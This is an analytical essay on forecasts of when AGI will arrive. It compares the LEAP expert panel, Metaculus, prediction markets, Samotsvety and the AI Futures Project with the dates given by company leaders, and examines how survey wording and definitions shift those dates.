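In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people five or six forecasting questions about once a month and will run for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe who took part in the first three surveys, or waves:

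| Group | People | Fee per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| US public | About 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers looked for people a government might consult, such as highly cited authors, contributors to the largest AI models and staff of leading think tanks. The panel gives much more weight to economists and policy specialists than AI Impacts does, and much less to junior researchers. Not every expert answers every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts.

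Sarma and colleagues think that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. If a new survey of different researchers gives an earlier date, the difference could come from the change in respondents. LEAP questions the same people each time, so its results can show whether individuals changed their forecasts.

Low and uneven response rates are a problem for the panel too. Of about 4,000 people on the organisers' main lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of an initial list of invitees but 8% of those who responded. The share of people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has directed a lot of money and attention to the risks of AI, was 14% on the initial list and 28%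 among those who responded.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, and their main results hardly changed. But giving more weight to the laboratory employees who answered can't show what their colleagues who ignored the invitation think, and those colleagues may know more about unreleased models.

### From 2050 to 2057

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

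- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A system that could do this for accountants but could do only 80% of a lawyer's tasks would fail, and so would one that cost ten times a lawyer's pay. A footnote to the same post instead describes AGI as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is harder to meet on performance but has no limit on cost.

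Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Because the years assume that AGI arrives, each percentage has to be multiplied by 80% to get the overall chance:

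| Before or by | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance grows by the same amount each year between 2050 and 2065, it therefore reaches 50% about halfway through that period, in 2057 or 2058. It probably reaches 50% a little earlier, because the yearly increase seems to shrink, from about 1.8 percentage points in the 2040s to 0.6 points after 2065.

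The same calculation gives superforecasters a 40% chance by 2047. If their range of years is about as wide as the experts', their overall median is around 2055.

Comparing the 2050 figure with a company leader's date understates the gap by about seven years. In February 2026, Amodei put roughly even odds on powerful AI within one to three years. About three months later, the median expert on LEAP gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039. Amodei gave a higher probability to a much earlier date, so choosing a different percentile can't reconcile these forecasts.

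### Medians don't multiply neatly

The overall chances in the table are estimates, because the 80% and the 2050 come from separate questions. The panelist with the middle answer to one may not be the panelist with the middle answer to the other. Suppose the panel had only three members:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | If so, chance by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 95% | 90% | 86% |
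| Inés | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Tom | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, as it does for LEAP, but the median panelist's overall chance is 16%. Pairing the same answers differently could give 48%.

The shortcut works exactly when ranking panelists by how sure they are that AGI will arrive gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, because the same person then has the median answer to both questions. Real panelists probably come fairly close to this, since someone who thinks current methods will lead to AGI has reason to be confident and to expect it early. So 40% by 2050 is a sensible estimate, but the method is too imprecise for the difference between a median of 2057 and one of 2055 to mean much.

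### Forecasting a vote

LEAP's AGI question is about when panelists will say AGI exists, which may differ from when it actually does. The organisers use questions like this because they can score forecasts against a vote. After OpenAI's president announced the AGI era in September 2026, it was clear that people could disagree about whether AGI had arrived. A panelist who expects the technology in 2045 might add a few years for half of their colleagues to accept it. The vote is also hypothetical for most of the dates in question, because nobody knows whether LEAP will still exist in 2050.

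An earlier LEAP question, from the first wave, caused a misunderstanding. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert's answer for this scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the chance that rapid progress would happen.

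But respondents had been asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. The organisers corrected the wording but maintained that the main findings stood. Because the question was long and complicated, many respondents may have given a probability anyway, so it's hard to say what the 23% measures. The AGI question is better because it asked directly for the probability of a majority.

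LEAP's requirement that AGI be commercially available could also delay the date. In Wave 9, held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If a government kept AGI off the market, a company could have it in its laboratory without meeting LEAP's definition. Amodei's forecast would already have come true, because his definition of powerful AI doesn't require it to be for sale.

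### Why panelists expect a longer wait

In the first waves, panelists who expected fast progress mostly extended existing trends. Several pointed to METR's time horizons or expected AI to speed up its own development. Those who expected slow progress cited shortages of energy and training data, or thought the field would need a new kind of AI. Others thought institutions would be the bottleneck. One expert wrote, "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years," and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

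An objection about institutions is a good reason to doubt early dates for economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt early dates for AGI as Wave 8 defined it, since a system could meet both conditions before most employers had adopted it.

In Wave 8, panelists also predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate took a human expert 1.5 hours. If that length kept doubling every 4.6 months, the rate the UN panel reported for time horizons, it would reach eight hours by about March 2027.

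The typical expert's date therefore implies that progress on these tasks will slow sharply. That could happen, but the first new result suggested otherwise. Before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at just over three hours, close to what experts had forecast for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that Wave 4's forecasts for a programming test were also too low.

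No single figure represents the panel well. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts. The other 49% came from individual experts' own uncertainty and would have remained even if they had all given the same central estimates.

### Do people in the industry expect AI sooner?

In LEAP's first three waves, AI company employees mostly did not expect faster progress than professors, although they should have if private information or selection explains the gap. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of four groups (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers) on 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and the industry group was not consistently more optimistic.

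Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results out of 408, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, and someone who gives a high forecast for 2027 will usually give a high one for 2030. A single difference, whether real or due to chance, can therefore produce several significant results.

The result counts against the idea that working in AI makes people expect rapid progress. It is weaker evidence on whether private information does, because only 20 of the 76 industry professionals worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and not all of those 20 would have seen unreleased models. With groups this small, the comparison could also miss a moderate difference. None of the questions was about when AGI will arrive, the subject on which company leaders differ most from outsiders.

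Superforecasters and experts also gave similar answers in the first three waves. Their answers did not differ significantly in 69% of the 68 forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts. In Wave 8, however, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour tasks. The three-year difference between the medians is small given their wide ranges, so it does not establish that superforecasters now generally expect faster progress than experts.

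### Large effects by 2040, with or without AGI

LEAP's panelists think AI could transform society before it meets their definition of AGI. In Wave 8 they used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, the level of the rise of humans.

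Together, these add up to a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Both figures can be right, since transformative AI doesn't have to match people at everything. They aren't fully comparable, though, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Level 9 also includes the printing press, which probably falls short of Karnofsky's standard.

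The same experts expect fairly modest economic growth even if AI advances quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers Wave 10 in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 5% annual growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. That is more than double the recent rate but half of Nadella's 10% test. The median expert gave those countries only a one-in-ten chance of meeting that test. A related survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, produced a similar figure of around 4%. The panel therefore disagrees with company leaders about what very capable AI would do to the economy, as well as when it will arrive.

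#### What changed in nine months

The institute had asked the Richter scale question before, in Wave 1 in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. Their average expected level rose:

| Group | Wave 1 (2025) | Wave 8 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

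About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The level people considered most likely shifted more clearly. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century", the label for level 8, grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

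These are the same people, so changes in who answered can't explain the rise. The institute's title says the panelists updated their "timelines", but the repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, and a panelist can expect a larger impact without expecting AGI any sooner. Waves 9 and 10 covered AI's risks and benefits and did not revisit the AGI date.

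## Which forecasters moved after 2023, and how far the gap closed

LEAP has asked its panel for an AGI date only once, so its surveys can't yet show how that date changes over time. The forecasting website Metaculus has a longer record, because its users can change their forecasts on any day. In 2020 their median date for AGI was about 50 years away. By 2023 it was eight years away and close to the company leaders' dates. Since then it has moved later and then earlier again, and is now only about a year from where it was in 2023.

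### How a crowd arrives at a date

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Each user spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines these answers into one forecast. The site scores users on their accuracy, and The Decoder explains that this gives them a reason to update when there is news. But it can't score AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, so for now users build their reputations on other subjects.

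Metaculus asks about an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", and a harder one, "general AI". Most of the AGI dates people quote come from the harder one. According to The Decoder, it requires a single system to fool a judge who is trying to expose it as a machine, assemble something like a car from written instructions, show expertise in many fields, pass difficult intelligence tests and explain its own actions. 80,000 Hours considers this both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so the assembly requirement could push the date years past the point when AI can do most office work. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to work alone on a long project or have a new scientific idea.

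On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders are treating the event as about 30% likely. Each market covers only one deadline, so estimating a date requires a series of them. *Forecasting AGI* describes how a user of Manifold, where people bet play money, set up a market for each coming year. The median date is the first year whose market is above 50%. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that Manifold and Metaculus may give different dates because of their wording, since Manifold's version requires an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can and doesn't mention robots.

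Some markets use real money. TechBullion reported that in January 2026 Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while Polymarket's price implied a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The Kalshi figure is hard to reconcile with Metaculus, whose users gave roughly a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 from any company, if the yearly chance is constant between 2029 and 2033. OpenAI can't be more likely to build AGI than the whole industry, so the two groups must have been forecasting different events or disagreed about the odds. Long-range markets also tie up traders' money for years, which makes betting against a price that looks wrong less attractive.

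Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that pools forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026 it showed a median AGI date of 2031 and an 80% range from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a catalogue of AGI predictions. The dashboard combines questions with different wording, some of them about passing a Turing test, so its median doesn't correspond to a single definition of AGI. It also isn't independent of Metaculus, whose forecasts it includes.

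### From 50 years to four

| When | Metaculus median for general AI | Wait at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 years |
| 2023 | October 2031 | 8 years |
| January 2025 | 2031 | 6–7 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7–8 years |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

The users' median date moved about 26 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, then shifted by a net 11 months over the next three years. The wait until that date has halved since 2023, mainly because time has passed.

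According to *Timeline*, the forecasters' median moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in late 2025. For February 2026, 80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates are two years later than they were a year earlier.

Part of that two-year delay came from 2025 ending without AGI. In January 2025, users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, or about 8% for each of the three years. Spreading 2025's 8% over the later years makes the median eight to ten months later. The rest of the delay came from users changing their minds.

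By July 2026 Metaculus users had reversed their earlier shift towards later dates for general AI. Their forecast was 8 November 2030, three years earlier than in February. The date for weakly general AI hardly moved, going from October 2027 in December 2025 to September 2027. If better models had persuaded people that AGI was closer, both dates should have moved. The date for weakly general AI may have barely changed because the question is about when someone will have built, tested and publicly announced such a system, and a laboratory with a capable model may have little interest in running an old set of tests on it. In 2023 the median for this easier milestone was January 2026, which has now passed.

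### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with an excellent record, mostly on questions about politics and technology that close within a year. In late 2022 its members gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. They met again on 21 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, and their average forecast was much earlier:

| AGI by | Average chance | Lowest and highest member |
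|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 20% and 40% |
| 2050 | 63% | 44% and 75% |
| 2100 | 81% | 67% and 93% |

Samotsvety's date for a 50% chance moved about two decades or more earlier in a few months, although Samotsvety (2023) described the old figures as only "a bit lower" than the new ones. The new average date was 2041. The 2022 forecast didn't include a 50% date, but if the chance had grown evenly between 2042 and 2100, it would have reached 50% in about 2068. More of the growth probably fell in the earlier years, so a date around 2060 is a better guess.

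Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass for human under hostile questioning when compared with a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. It told its members to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore awkward edge cases. The 80,000 Hours review mistakenly lists the forecast as using Metaculus's four-part definition, which includes robotics.

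The 2041 date also depends on how the eight members' forecasts are combined, and reasonable methods give dates from 2038 to 2043. The 2041 figure is the mean of their individual dates, which is pulled later because one member said 2050 and another said 2060. The median is 2038. Atkinson, who was adding the forecast to a literature review for the research group Epoch, instead fitted a curve to each member's answers and combined the curves, which gave a 28% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2043.

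Samotsvety gave three reasons for the change. Its members had had more time to think. They had also used the newest systems, had seen what other people were building with them, and knew that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Finally, they relied less than before on general rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far.

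The change of method matters because a rule like this doesn't take into account what AI can do. If each year since researchers founded the field in 1956 counts as a failed attempt at AGI, then after 66 failures the chance of success within the next 20 years is 20 divided by 87, or 23%, with or without the release of ChatGPT. By January 2023, most of the team was instead considering how AI might progress year by year and how a slowdown or a war over Taiwan would affect that progress. Some members still gave substantial weight to the general rules.

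TechBullion reported that Samotsvety had updated its forecast in January 2026, with eight forecasters taking part, and that AGI now looked closer than it had in 2022. This appears to be the 2023 forecast misdated, since that forecast also had eight participants and included the same comparison with 2022. If so, readers of the article would wrongly think that one of the best forecasting teams had recently confirmed its dates, when the figures are nearly four years old.

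### The AI Futures Project goes later, then earlier

Eli Lifland took part in Samotsvety's discussions and is now one of the main forecasters at the AI Futures Project, so the two groups overlap. In the nine months after the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to late 2030. The project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

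In April 2026 the group's dates moved the other way. Kokotajlo and Lifland both chose earlier medians for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's at around mid-2029.

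The AI Futures Project said that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. It argued that if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some of them do expect one is some evidence for it.

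#### A forecast from four numbers

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update moved its dates only slightly earlier, but it changed how the group reached them. Its model had relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagree about whether the trend in time horizons will speed up. So the group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

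The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well:

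| Kokotajlo's estimates, with one change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| No change | May 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, while a METR study had found a multiplier of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo chose a multiplier of 2, between the two estimates.

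The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admitted they might have leaned towards numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift estimates. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

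In August the group also clarified that its dates now assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible. Its published notes had previously implied that the dates allowed for government slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Small changes between its older and newer dates may therefore reflect this clarification.

By then Kokotajlo gave even odds that, before 2029, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones. (In November, as Lifland and colleagues explain, the whole group moved to 2027 after METR's study of Anthropic.)

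### The gap, year by year

People often exaggerate the gap by comparing forecasts from different years. In 2025 a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company leaders' statements were weak evidence, and cited experts' much later dates, including 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. The experts gave the 2116 date in 2023, for a far harder milestone than any the leaders were discussing.

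The table below compares forecasts made in the same year. It measures the gap from 2028, Shane Legg's long-standing date for AGI, because he is the only leader with a usable forecast from each of the four years. For 2025 and 2026, the table also gives the dates by which other leaders thought AGI was at least 50% likely to arrive.

| Year | Company leaders | Independent group | Median date | Years after 2028 |
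|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Legg: 2028 | Metaculus | 2057 | 29 |
| | | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2060 | 32 |
| | | XPT superforecasters | 2060 | 32 |
| | | XPT experts | 2046 | 18 |
| | | Samotsvety | Around 2060 (estimated) | About 32 |
| 2023 | Legg: 2028 | Metaculus | 2031 | 3 |
| | | Samotsvety | 2041 | 13 |
| | | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2047 | 19 |
| 2025 | Legg: 2028; Altman: by January 2029; Hassabis: 2030 | Metaculus, January | 2031 | 3 |
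| | | Kokotajlo, April | 2028 | 0 |
| 2026 | Legg: 2028; Amodei: 2028 to early 2029; Hassabis: 2030, then 2028 or 2029 | Metaculus, February | 2033 | 5 |
| | | Kokotajlo, April | Mid-2029 | 1 |
| | | Goodheart Labs dashboard, May | 2031 | 3 |
| | | Metaculus, July | 2030 | 2 |
| | | LEAP superforecasters | About 2055 | 27 |
| | | LEAP experts | About 2057 | 29 |

Kokotajlo is missing from the first two years because he worked at OpenAI then.

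Outside forecasters changed their dates far more than the company leaders, who hardly changed theirs. Metaculus users and Samotsvety moved their dates earlier by about two decades or more, and surveyed researchers by 13 years. Sarma and colleagues note that the researchers' date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. Among the leaders, Legg kept his date, Hassabis moved his a year or two earlier, and Amodei and Musk moved their earliest dates later.

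It is harder to judge how much superforecasters moved. Their median was 2060 in 2022 and about 2055 in 2026, but different people answered each time. LEAP's definition of AGI is also much harder to meet than the 2022 tournament's, so the five-year difference understates the change. Even so, the 2026 forecast from LEAP's experts was as far from Legg's as the Metaculus forecast had been in 2022.

The size of the gap also depends on which leader is compared. The gap between Metaculus and Hassabis's January 2026 date of 2030 had vanished by July. It was much wider for Anthropic, the only AI company with an official date, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Anthropic's Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still expected something like its "powerful AI" by about early 2027. Over the next few months, the Metaculus median slipped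 to late 2033, so the gap with Anthropic grew to almost seven years.

These dates are for different kinds of AI. Metaculus's question requires a robot that can build a car and Legg's "minimal AGI" doesn't, which may explain some of the gap between their dates.

### Did new evidence change their minds?

The obvious explanation for the narrowing is that AI got much better and outsiders noticed. The largest changes were between forecasts made before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Samotsvety cited its experience with new systems as a reason for its change. The changes have also been in the right direction so far, since most outside forecasters had still expected slower progress than occurred when Todd scored them in October 2026.

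Sarma and colleagues add that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does, though perhaps by less than they suggest, because everyone was reacting to the same few product releases. If ChatGPT made AGI look closer than it was, all of these forecasts would have erred in the same direction.

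The forecasts from 2025 fit this explanation less well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests, AI began to improve two to three times as fast in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. (These work through a problem at length before answering.) That pace continued throughout 2025. Forecasters who were following measured progress should have moved to earlier dates in 2025, but Metaculus users and Kokotajlo both moved to later ones.

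In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that the mood around AI has swung up and down since 2021 "somewhat independently" of the technology. OpenAI's GPT-5 was exactly on trend in 2025, but the public saw it as a flop. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, he tried some new ones and compared them to a powerful alien tool.

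A sudden change of opinion can be a sensible response to gradual progress. An agent that gets each step of a 50-step task right 98% of the time will finish the whole task without a mistake about 36% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% per step lifts that to 78%, turning the agent from a nuisance into a tool that can save a programmer a day's work. Wiblin similarly attributes the success of Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the change in late 2025, to a drop in the chance of a mistake at each step that was large enough to finally make handing over a task quicker than doing it.

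In 2025, some people also moved their dates back because of evidence that turned out to be weaker than it looked. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question. If that continued, AI would eventually cost more than the people it was meant to replace. Redwood Research then found that the cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's, even as the tasks got longer. The models were using more computing power mostly because people were giving them bigger jobs.

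Between January and July 2026, Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow AI closely. He didn't shorten it further because AI was still bad at messy, open-ended work. One AI agent had been running a shop in San Francisco for three months, and its bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent. The agent handled the daily business fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

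### The same people changed their dates

The dates could also have moved without anyone changing their mind, if people who expect AGI soon joined the forecasting sites and sceptics left. This is a real concern for Metaculus, which may attract AI enthusiasts.

It can't explain Samotsvety's change, because nearly the same people took part both times. Nor can it explain a similar pattern in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which follows named forecasters from 2023 to April 2026. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Todd, Amodei, Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, and the chart shows the Metaculus crowd alongside them:

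- From 2023 to early 2025, most moved earlier. Tamay Besiroglu was an exception.
- During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd all moved later. Only Todd moved earlier.
- Between January and April 2026, everyone who gave a new date moved earlier.

The definitions don't match perfectly, and FutureSearch says its shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some people. The list also covers only people who publish precise forecasts and revise them, so it can't show whether less engaged researchers changed their opinions. Still, individuals on the list moved their dates later and earlier when the Metaculus crowd did, so newcomers are unlikely to be the main reason the crowd's date changed.

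The FutureSearch forecaster saw a problem with their own updates, which was that they more or less knew which way the next one would go. Someone who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now, because they already think the current one is too late. If other forecasters feel the same, published dates lag behind what they believe.

### How much do forecasters copy one another?

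Forecasters influence one another, and some say so. In August 2026 Kokotajlo calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff that the extra speed from AI was doubling about every 3.6 months. He used 5 months in his forecast instead, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought progress was slower. In the simple uplift model, the slower doubling moves his date for an automated coder from November 2027 to May 2028.

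This was sensible, because other people's opinions are evidence. But it means that when Kokotajlo and Lifland give similar dates, their opinions aren't independent. The companies influence them too. The AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's staff surveys and revenue in its forecasts, and in April it gave some weight to company researchers' predictions.

In 2025, while company leaders were giving confident early dates in public, the gap widened on Metaculus, and Kokotajlo's date went from level with Legg's to more than two years later. If outsiders had simply been copying the executives, the gap should have kept closing. Copying may have made outsiders' dates more alike, but it doesn't explain why they all moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

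### Always the same distance away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. On this view, people choose a distance that feels right, close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check, and the predicted date gets later as the years pass.

Some early predictions put human-level AI about 20 years away. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon, who said in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. But in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted human-level AI in only three to eight years. The archive also leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how far away people usually thought human-level AI was.

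Most modern forecasts don't fit the joke, because the predicted wait has shortened instead of staying about the same. On Metaculus it fell from 50 years to 8 between 2020 and 2023, and among surveyed researchers it nearly halved between 2016 and 2023. The one exception is 2025, when the wait on Metaculus stayed at roughly seven years. Musk's predictions fit the joke better than the outsiders' predictions, because his dates have moved later about as fast as time has passed.

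The inventor Ray Kurzweil has not changed his date. In 1999 he predicted that AI would pass the Turing test in 2029, and *Timeline* still lists him under that year. His date was once decades earlier than most other forecasters' dates, but by July 2026 it was less than two years earlier than the Metaculus median for a harder test.

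## How much of the gap comes from definitions

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, one group of researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a similar group gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which is nearly the same milestone. That 69-year difference is more than twice the 29 years between Amodei's date and the one implied by LEAP's experts, so wording could in principle account for the whole gap.

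### Every task or every job

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent a question about either every task or every occupation, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions about AI. Both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption".

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but in 2016, 2022 and 2023 researchers put it at least 69 years later. Their answers were also unstable. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for full automation moved later by more than 25 years, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by one year.

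Some of the 69 years come from the way AI Impacts calculates its dates. Half of the people asked about occupations gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers stop at 2073. AI Impacts estimated later probabilities by fitting a curve, which must eventually reach 100% even for someone who thinks full automation may never happen. A former AI Impacts employee makes this point in a forum post, *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, and is comfortable reading "2116" as "maybe never". The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, depend less on the far end of the curve and were only ten years apart.

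Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. They and the former employee consider several explanations:

- **Disruption.** Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain the difference, researchers would have to expect something that sets AI back by decades, which Covid didn't. The former employee also doubts that most people read closely enough for the missing sentence to matter.
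- **Adoption.** Some people may have forecast when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND report, where they write that full automation requires "economic deployment". Respondents, who took about 16 minutes over the whole survey, could easily have made it too. But to explain the whole difference, they would have to expect employers to keep paying people for more than 50 years to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply.
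- **Physical work.** People may picture tasks as desk work and occupations as including plumbing.
- **Examples.** Before the question about full automation, respondents gave dates for replacing truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. According to the former employee, the HLMI group had instead seen four tasks from a list that included folding laundry. Harder examples may have led to later dates.

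The survey contains some evidence against the explanation about physical work. Respondents who were asked about full automation also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. They also expected machines to replace AI researchers later than surgeons. If robotics were the main obstacle, they should have expected surgeons to be replaced later.

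The former employee's best guess is that people think of a "task" as something small and well specified. The answers fit this, because researchers expected machines to replace AI researchers only after HLMI, which is impossible if HLMI includes every task an AI researcher does. One check would be whether people who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

If the guess is right, 2047 is a date for something less than AGI, and the gap between researchers and company leaders is wider than it looks. A third set of answers suggests otherwise. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human ability since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, or 2042. That is close to the HLMI date and far from 2116, although reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

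In its second experiment, described in the section on surveys, AI Impacts changed only the form of the answer. The 837 people who gave probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years later than the 875 who gave years. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke. Two groups can therefore give dates 17 years apart without disagreeing about AI or what HLMI means.

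### What each milestone requires

People use "timelines" for forecasts of very different events. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the first AI with a particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth.

Even forecasts of AI's abilities differ in what the AI must be able to do. Two of the milestones in the table below come from the AI Futures Project. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could use only one or the other. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is, in the project's words, "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

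| Milestone | Robotics | Low cost | Deployment | Top-expert performance | Agreement that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
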